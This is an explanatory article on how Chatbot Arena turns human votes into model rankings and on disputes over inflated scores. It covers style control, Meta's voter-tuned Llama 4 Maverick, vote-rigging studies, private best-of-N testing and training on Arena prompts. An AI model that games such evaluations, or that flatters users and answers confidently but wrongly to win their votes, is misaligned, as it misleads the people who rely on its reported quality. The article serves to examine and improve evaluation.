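# Chatbot Arena scores: their growth since 2023 and the disputes over inflated rankings

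## How votes become a score

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model and publish the scores as a leaderboard, one of the most widely cited in the field. LMSYS, a group of academic researchers, opened the site with members of the SkyLab at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes from the first week. The project later became a company, LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026.

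In each comparison, called a battle, a user types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the user votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Users who can't decide can continue the conversation before voting. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes from users who could already see the names don't count toward the leaderboard.

Live voting was appealing because fixed tests have weaknesses. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the site's method, points out that the questions in a fixed test can leak into training data, that scores bunch near the maximum as models improve, and that many things people ask of a chatbot have no answer key. Arena's visitors bring new prompts every day, and a contest between two models has no maximum score, since a voter can always prefer one good answer to another. By January 2024 the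 site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

### From online Elo to the Bradley-Terry model

Raw win rates would mislead, because a model that wins 60% of its battles against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins half against strong ones. LMSYS therefore borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

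P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B stand for the two models' scores. In the version that LMSYS used at first, "online" Elo, every model starts at 1000 and the software updates both scores after each battle:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. K scales how much each vote changes a rating. With K at 4, the value in Arena's early code, a win between two equally rated models raises the winner's rating by 2 points and lowers the loser's by 2.

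Elo scores that are updated after each battle depend on the order of the battles. Suppose K is 32 and two models, both at 1000, win one battle each against each other. The model that wins first rises to 1016, which makes it the slight favourite, so it loses more than 16 points in the second battle. It ends at about 998.5 and its opponent at 1001.5, although their records are identical. This bias toward recent games is useful in chess because players improve or decline, but most AI models do not change after release. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration from LMSYS in which running the same battles in reverse shifted the online ratings substantially. LMSYS had tried to reduce the problem by shuffling the battles 1,000 times and combining the results, which gave stable scores but error ranges that were too wide.

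LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, by which time the site had more than 130,000 votes, announced the change to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It keeps the prediction formula and drops the sequence. The software looks at all battles at once and searches for the set of scores under which the whole record of votes is most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all battles, of

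y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance that A wins and y is the actual result, again with 0.5 for a tie. This is an ordinary logistic regression. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, a study of Arena battles that involve images, spell out the coding: each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the model shown first, −1 in the column of its opponent and 0 everywhere else. The regression coefficients are the models' strengths. Arena can add further columns to the same regression, which is how its style control corrects for length and formatting.

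At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as that model actually had. If A takes 60 of 100 battles against B, and neither has met anyone else, the fit puts A 70 points ahead, because the formula predicts a 60% win rate for a 70-point lead. If B then takes 60 of 100 against C, B stands 70 points above C, and A stands about 141 above C even though the two have never met. The formula converts that lead into a 69% chance of winning. LMSYS found that the new method ranked the models almost exactly as the shuffled Elo scores had. The new scores were more stable, and their error ranges were narrower and better founded.

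### What a point is worth

Since only the difference between two scores enters the formula, every lead converts into an expected share of battles:

| Lead in points | Expected share of battles won |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 24 | 53% |
| 39 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The shares count a tie as half a win, so a model with a 24-point lead might win 40 of 100 battles, tie 26 and lose 34. A lead of this size can separate models by several places on the leaderboard, but it is hard to notice in ordinary use. A person who tried both models on a dozen prompts would have a fair chance of preferring the lower-ranked one.

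Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions. Two models at 1500 and 1400 are 100 points apart, just as they would be at 600 and 500. The votes determine only the gaps between scores, so someone has to choose the overall level. Arena usually multiplies the raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 so that the scores resemble chess ratings, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic".

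One common way to set the overall level of the scores is to use an anchor, a model whose score the software holds at a chosen value. A copy of Arena's early ranking code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, shifts all Bradley-Terry scores so that LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, scores exactly 800. LLaMA-13B had scored 932 in the launch table, which used online Elo, but the difference is not evidence that the model got worse. Arena does not name a current anchor in the evaluation rules it published in April 2026.

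The choice affects how scores change over time. Online Elo takes from the loser exactly the points it gives the winner, so if every model starts at 1000, the average stays at 1000 and strong new models push older ones down. With an old model as the anchor, the bottom of the scale stays fixed and new models accumulate above it. A record top score then shows only a greater distance from older models.

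Other published fits place the same model at different levels. LMSYS listed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1153 in its December 2023 table, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of about 1.8 million Arena battles, sets it at 1000 by definition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1124 points in the example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking software, but 1462 on a 2025 LMArena leaderboard for hard prompts. Those two fits also use different votes, so even the gaps between models need not match. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives the general rule that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted".

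### Confidence intervals

Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so a different sample of visitors would have produced a slightly different score. The leaderboard shows this uncertainty as a confidence interval, given as plus or minus a number of points. For its first years, Arena estimated the interval by bootstrapping. Its software drew votes at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until it had as many as the original, then refit all the scores. It repeated this a hundred times or more and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company switched to a formula that gives nearly the same ranges with far less computing. It also began giving rarer battles more weight to offset the imbalance between old and new models. This widened the intervals and produced more ties in the ranking.

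More votes narrow the interval around a score, but slowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error is about 400 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many votes. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard, and at that number the rule gives a 95% interval of about ±25 points.

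In November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the leaderboard with 1527 ±10 points from 4,262 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 ±5 from 27,193 votes. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525, so they overlap for most of Argon's range. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from 18 points in Carbon's favor to 4 points in Argon's. The votes favor Carbon but don't establish that it is ahead, and even a lead of exactly 7 points would mean that Carbon is expected to win 51 of 100 battles against Argon.

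Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare them. Two models with intervals of ±10 and a gap of 15 points overlap, but the uncertainty of their difference is only about ±14, so the lead is probably real. Chiang and colleagues apply the same cautious test in their rankings, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Carbon and Argon therefore share first place. The intervals cover only random variation in the votes, however. If voters as a group favour something other than quality, more votes will narrow the interval around the same skewed score.

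### What the fit assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives every AI model a single, fixed strength. LMSYS encountered the limits of this assumption in 2023, when it separated the previously pooled votes for the March and June versions of GPT-4 for the new method. The March version scored about 49 points higher. Users or their prompts might have changed over the summer, or people might have preferred the older version. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and its results remained strong after 1,000 new votes. Companies can also alter a model without changing its name. A single strength hides differences between tasks as well. A model that excels at code but is weak at fiction gets one score, which depends on how many people ask for each.

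Putting all models on one line also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C by more than either margin. Human preferences don't always follow this pattern. Say A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A and C split theirs evenly. The best-fitting scores put A about 23 points above B, and B about 23 points above C. These scores imply that A beats B 53% of the time instead of the actual 60%, and that A beats C 57% of the time instead of 50%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. Chiang and colleagues note that their error ranges remain valid in large samples even when the scoring model is wrong in this way. The ranges then apply to the best-fitting scores, which depend on how much weight each pairing gets.

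This is one reason the battles have to be representative. Arena does not pair all models equally often and may show new or leading ones more. It therefore reweights the votes, which it says keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting can correct for how often particular models meet, but not for voters or prompts that never reached the site. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Arena can also change the mix itself. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. These battles lean toward longer and harder prompts, coding and precise instructions.

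Finally, the comparisons have to form a connected network. If no chain of battles linked two groups of models, adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well, so the gap between the groups would be arbitrary. If only a few battles link them, the estimated gap depends on those few. This affects comparisons across years, because a 2023 model and a 2026 model may never have faced each other and may be linked only through a chain of models in between. These assumptions are even less likely to hold when companies choose among private test versions and Arena retires older models.

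### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tested whether removing a very small number of votes, chosen for their effect, would change the top-ranked model. In one set of Arena votes, removing two moved first place from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Those two votes were 0.003% of the total, which implies a set of roughly 57,000 to 80,000 votes.

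Both were upsets. In one battle, a user asked how to package Python code so that others could install it, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small early open model, to the one from GPT-4-0125-preview. In the other, a student asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from another small model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets affect scores more than expected results do because the fit responds to the gap between the result and the prediction. For a model 400 points ahead of its opponent, a loss pulls its score down ten times as hard as a win pushes it up. The calculation doesn't include the prompt or how close the two answers were, so removing other votes with the same pattern could have had the same effect.

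The study searched for the most damaging votes, and deleting two votes at random would almost never have changed the order. Two votes among tens of thousands also cannot move a score far. For a model with a few thousand battles, deleting one upset shifts the score by a fraction of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically level. They were also close in a larger set of 511,252 battles, where LMSYS listed them at 1251.9 and 1249.2, a gap that predicts a 50.4% win rate. LMSYS gave these figures in reply to *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, in which the user eduagarcia asked about small discrepancies in the scores of March 2024. The discrepancies, of up to 0.4 points, arose because the software stopped searching for the best-fitting scores slightly too early, and they vanished when LMSYS set a stricter stopping rule. The study is good evidence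 against reading much into first place when the margin is a point or two, but it gives no reason to doubt a lead of 100 points, which a handful of votes could not undo.

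## What sways votes besides the quality of the answer

Arena's voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. A model can therefore gain points by writing more or formatting the same content more attractively. By the summer of 2024, many users found some of the rankings odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model. LMSYS responded with style control, a correction that estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores.

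### Style control

The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, starts by measuring four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The software then compares the two answers in a battle on each measure:

difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After rescaling the four differences so that their effects are comparable, the software adds them to the Bradley-Terry regression as extra columns. The predicted chance that A wins becomes

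P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, the z's are the four style differences, and the γ's are coefficients measuring how strongly each difference sways voters. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and can separate them because each model writes more on some prompts than on others. If models generally do better in battles where they write more than usual, the regression attributes that gain to length.

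The leaderboard then shows only the strengths. A 100-point lead still means an expected 64% of the votes, but only when the two answers do not differ in style. *RSI Arena* (2026) explains this for its own ratings, which use the same method.

Length swayed votes far more than formatting did. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of the rescaled length difference raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to a 43-point lead. If a model led another by 70 points before the correction and its answers were typically one unit longer, style control would subtract 43 points for length, leaving a lead of 27. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

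The correction rearranged the upper part of the leaderboard:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The formatting correction helped Claude 3 Opus more than the length correction did, so its plain layout had probably lost it more votes than its brevity had. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first with or without the correction.

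Style control began as an option and has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Its coefficients have changed little over time, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025. But in August 2025 Arena went back to scores without style control on its separate web search leaderboard, where it had noticed that style affects votes differently.

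### What the correction misses

Style control may remove credit for real merit along with credit for padding. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right. The regression cannot separate the effect of the extra words on votes from that of the better reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials that would vary length and formatting.

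There is little evidence that correcting for formatting brings the ranking closer to the models' abilities. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined 127,092 battles from Compar:IA, a French site that works like Arena, and compared its rankings with seven tests of ability. The ranking with formatting controlled agreed slightly less well with all seven than the raw ranking did. The differences were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the correction does harm, but the study found no sign of a benefit.

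Style control also removes too little, since the regression can only correct for what the software measures. It doesn't measure flattery, such as praise for a user's weak business plan, or confident errors. Voters who don't know the answer to their own question may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* using deliberately flawed answers. Human and AI judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

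*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 paper by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used one of Google's Gemini models to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added the tones and the number of emojis to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

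These win rates overstate the effect of tone, because cheerful models may also be better in other ways. In the regression, which controls for each model's strength, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no separate effect. The extra terms still changed the rankings, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose tone is subdued, and lowering xAI's Grok-3.

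Votes also depend on an answer's position and the conversation before it. On the site as redesigned in 2025, users can continue a conversation after voting, and two newly drawn models then receive the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, but the decline was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in first ones. In the battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. It corrected for both by adding terms to the regression, as it did for style.

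### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a dispute arose over a Meta model that had reached second place on Arena after being tuned for the site's voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version, listed on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one people could download, and testers soon reported that Maverick performed noticeably worse on other platforms.

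Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena added that Meta should have stated openly that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena promised stricter rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

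The experimental version fell only from second place to fifth with style control switched on. If the gap between second place and 32nd reflects the tuning, length and formatting explain only a small part of Meta's gain. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental version also dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for sentiment. But a gap of 30 places can exaggerate the difference. The Decoder pointed out that many neighbouring models differed only slightly, and that widely used Anthropic models also ranked below older systems.

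Meta replied that this was a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly.

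In a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He cited this as a reason not to rely on Arena, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model, was not near the top either. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reported the interview, adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

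### Harder prompts and AI judges

A charming tone should count for less when the question is difficult and the user needs a correct answer. Arena therefore has a Hard Prompts category, which ranks models using only the votes on demanding questions. An AI model decides which prompts qualify, but people still choose the winners. In mid-2025, about 37% of prompts fell into this category.

The model LMArena uses to label hard prompts is only roughly accurate. LMArena checked it against a panel of four stronger AI models, counting a prompt as hard if at least two of them labelled it hard. The labelling model found 60% of the hard prompts, and about a fifth of those it selected were not hard by the panel's standard. In November 2025 Arena added a stricter selection, Arena Expert, which keeps only 5.5% of prompts and, according to Arena, separates models more sharply.

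Style sways votes even on hard questions. When LMSYS applied style control to the Hard Prompts category in 2024, GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth place to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a shared first. The category selects harder questions, but the users who ask them may be no better at spotting wrong answers.

Arena-Hard, which researchers from the same group introduced in 2024, replaces human voters with an AI judge. It consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. Comparing every model with every other would be expensive, so the judge compares each model's answers with those of a single reference model, called the anchor. (This is unrelated to the anchor that sets the level of the leaderboard's scores.) A developer can run the test without waiting for thousands of visitors to vote. Its makers reported a 98.6% correlation between its ranking and Arena's human ranking.

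*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) found much weaker agreement. The study ranked 22 models with Arena-Hard-v2.0, a newer version with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, using each model in turn as the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with Arena's text leaderboard averaged 0.48. It ranged from 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba.

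The contrast with 98.6% is partly due to the choice of statistic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A tau of 0.48 means that the rankings agree on 74% of pairs. Other common correlation measures usually give higher numbers for the same rankings. The mix of models also matters. Almost any sensible test can rank models that range from weak to strong, as those on Arena did in early 2024, but contemporary models of similar strength are much harder to rank.

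The choice of anchor explains some of the disagreement. A very strong anchor beats nearly every model, so its wins are little help in ranking the models it defeats. In the study, o3 beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A mid-ranking anchor separates the models better, but 750 prompts are still too few when two models are close. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that the test would need between about 1,000 and 1,400 prompts to detect reliably that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models' results differ.

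But a better anchor would not close most of the gap. Rankings from single anchors had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking that the same judge produced when it compared every pair of models directly. Since a single anchor reproduces the judge's full ranking fairly well, most of the disagreement must come from differences between the judge and Arena's voters, or between the 750 prompts and what people ask on the site. AI judges also share some of the voters' weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

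### Careless and false votes

The makers of automatic tests such as Arena-Hard use agreement with Arena as proof of quality, so bad votes on Arena can also mislead people who never look at its leaderboard. Zhao, Rush and Goyal studied the effect of such votes in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). They replaced some of the votes in a public set of about 55,000 battles between 64 models and tracked how three of the models ranked.

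Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones to imitate careless visitors. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. Because random votes favour no particular model, they mostly pull results towards an even split, turning a 60% win rate into 59%. The shifts in both directions are therefore largely noise among closely ranked models with few battles each. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody knows how many of Arena's real votes are careless.

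Hostile votes distorted the rankings more because they all favoured the same model. When 10% of the votes went to a chosen model regardless of the answers, each of the three models tested rose by at least four places. To do this, a company would need to recognise its own model's answers and get past Arena's checks. Zhao and colleagues tested those checks in October 2024 by sending 100 automated prompts to the live site, which accepted their votes. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the leaderboard.

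The number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank depends on the method. Voting only in battles where the favoured model appears is slow, because with more than 190 models on the site it would appear in about 1% of battles. Earlier researchers estimated that rising one place would take over 10,000 votes for low-ranked models and over 20,000 for high-ranked ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that hundreds can be enough. Because the regression links all the scores, false votes on other models can also change the favoured model's rank. In one of the paper's simulations, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places with rigged votes, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

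Min and colleagues worked with a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, not the real leaderboard, so their results show that manipulation is possible but not that anyone has done it. They had warned Arena in September 2024. Gaining a place takes the fewest false votes in the crowded middle of the table, where a few points separate many models. A model far below the leader would need many more to reach the top.

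Arena already had some protection at the time. It used bot detection, limited daily votes from each internet address, thinned out the most repeated prompts, and compared each visitor's votes with past patterns. Zhao and colleagues suggested asking voters to explain their choices and checking whether a visitor's votes, taken together, imply a ranking of models similar to other people's. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two of its filters. The filter for repeated prompts then removed about 10% of all votes, and the filter for conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to removed less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

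That last filter is slightly at odds with an earlier post in which LMArena called its votes high-quality because unpaid visitors take part out of genuine interest. Bad votes on open-ended questions are also hard to tell from honest but unusual ones, because even careful people disagree about which answers are better. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to such questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement never rose above 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

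## Private testing, unequal sampling and the operator's interests

A company can also gain points without false votes, by testing several versions of a model on Arena under code names and publishing only the best score. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had tested many private variants while smaller competitors did not know that Arena allowed it. They also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and had withdrawn many models without notice. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

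Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own Command and Aya models on Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when Cohere asked the organisers why its Aya Expanse model appeared in so few battles.

The study combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Arena's public data leaves out private variants, so the researchers wrote a script that played 5,864 battles on the live site between January and March 2025. The script asked each model to identify itself and always voted for a tie. Arena filters out such conversations, so the script should not have affected the scores.

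### Private testing

On the main leaderboard, the script found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta tested its variants just before releasing Llama 4, the family that includes Maverick. The count is approximate because it relies on the models' replies about their own identity. Most of the 27 named Meta or its Llama models in ten or more replies, but two did so only once, and a model that another company built from Llama might give the same answer. On the other hand, the replies from 14 variants never identified their makers. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

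Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing of several models at once began before the period their data covers. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A company can hardly develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

LMArena denied any favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that large companies test more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere itself to test nine unreleased models since January 2025. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.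 Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested what a company could gain from submitting several variants of a model to Arena. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena had not been told that the copies were identical. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

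LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies, and that these intervals overlapped. The May 2025 version includes them, and they do overlap. Each copy's interval was about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The gap still moved a model past four others, but only because those models were too close together to rank reliably. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one of them.

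### What the best of many tries gains

Testing N variants and publishing only the highest score is called best-of-N selection. It inflates the score because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. If both luck and true strength follow a bell curve, the expected gain over an average variant is

gain = m × √(noise² + spread²)

Here noise is the standard error of each score, and spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths. The factor m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for two variants to 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck but not the part that came from differences in strength, so the share that lasts is spread² / (noise² + spread²).

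With a noise of 5 points, the formula gives these gains:

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally strong | Gain if true strengths have a spread of 25 | Part of that gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 39 | 38 |
| 20 | 9 | 48 | 46 |
| 27 | 10 | 51 | 49 |
| 50 | 11 | 57 | 55 |

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. This matches the case in which all variants are equally strong. For the same case, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points, but their formula uses an upper bound in place of m. The exact value lowers their figure to about 14, so the two sides nearly agree. If the early votes stay in the record, 3,000 new votes would only halve the 11-point gain, and reducing it to about one point would take 27,000.

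The larger disagreement is about variants that truly differ. The May 2025 version of the paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants, in a summary box, and about 50 points from testing 20, in the main text. These figures cannot both be right under the same assumptions, since testing more variants cannot reduce the gain. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a spread of about 65 points among them, while a gain of 50 from 20 would require a spread of about 26. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread behind the 100-point claim arbitrarily. That criticism is fair, because the result depends almost entirely on the spread, which nobody outside the companies has measured. The NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for the gain.

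If the variants' true scores have a spread of 25 points, a company that tests 20 variants keeps a gain of about 46 points even after unlimited voting. Singh and colleagues call this a selection bias that does not vanish, but the published score would be accurate for the model the company chose. LMArena argued that a benchmark should work this way, because companies and users both benefit when it helps identify the best model.

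Users benefit if the chosen variant is better in general, but it may have won only because it suits the tastes of Arena's voters, and the score doesn't show which. The Llama 4 Maverick case shows how much suiting those tastes can raise a score, but it isn't representative of ordinary selection, because Meta had deliberately tuned the tested version for Arena's voters. Best-of-N selection is also unfair if only some companies use it. In one of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker tested several variants while the other company entered only one.

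Variants of the same model may also succeed and fail together, which makes extra tries less useful. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants may need the same statistical correction as only 5 to 19 independent ones. They mainly studied a leaderboard of fixed tests, where every variant answers the same questions. On Arena, each variant gets different voters and prompts, so the chance errors in their scores are probably more independent.

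Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company can improve its chance of ranking first by entering copies of a competitive model, even if it enters them openly and voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Each copy receives its own random sample of votes, so each is another chance to score high by luck. The effect matters because strong models are closely matched. When the paper was written, the first-ranked model was expected to win only 58% of its battles against the 20th.

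Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models before the votes count. If the votes contradict a company's ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks A above B. If A scores 1450 and B 1460, both receive 1450. If A scores 1460 and B 1450, A keeps its 1460. In both cases the company's best score is A's, as it would be if the company had entered only A.

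Even when each company enters only one model, the leader's score is likely to be slightly too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting any leaderboard favors models whose scores were raised by chance errors, as well as models with more ability.

### Unequal shares of the data

Singh and colleagues measured how often each model appeared in the battles their script collected. A private Google variant called "enigma" took part in 34% of them on one day in January 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share in late February. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

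These percentages come from single days with 100 to 152 battles, and Reka's is based on five appearances. Comparing each company's highest day also exaggerates the difference, because a company with more models on the site has more chances of an extreme result. Best-of-N selection inflates scores for the same reason. Even so, a tenfold difference is too large to be due to chance. LMArena did not deny favouring some models, but said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

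Over the whole period, closed models received 61.4% of the data, with 20.4% of the total going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the paper had counted only some of them. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. There were also more closed models, and on average each received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as a fully open one.

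Battles are valuable to companies because they show what Arena's visitors ask. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Old prompts also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by training a small Cohere model in three ways, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult prompts with an AI judge:

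| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly, so the researchers concluded that the Arena data had improved its performance on Arena-style prompts but not its general ability.

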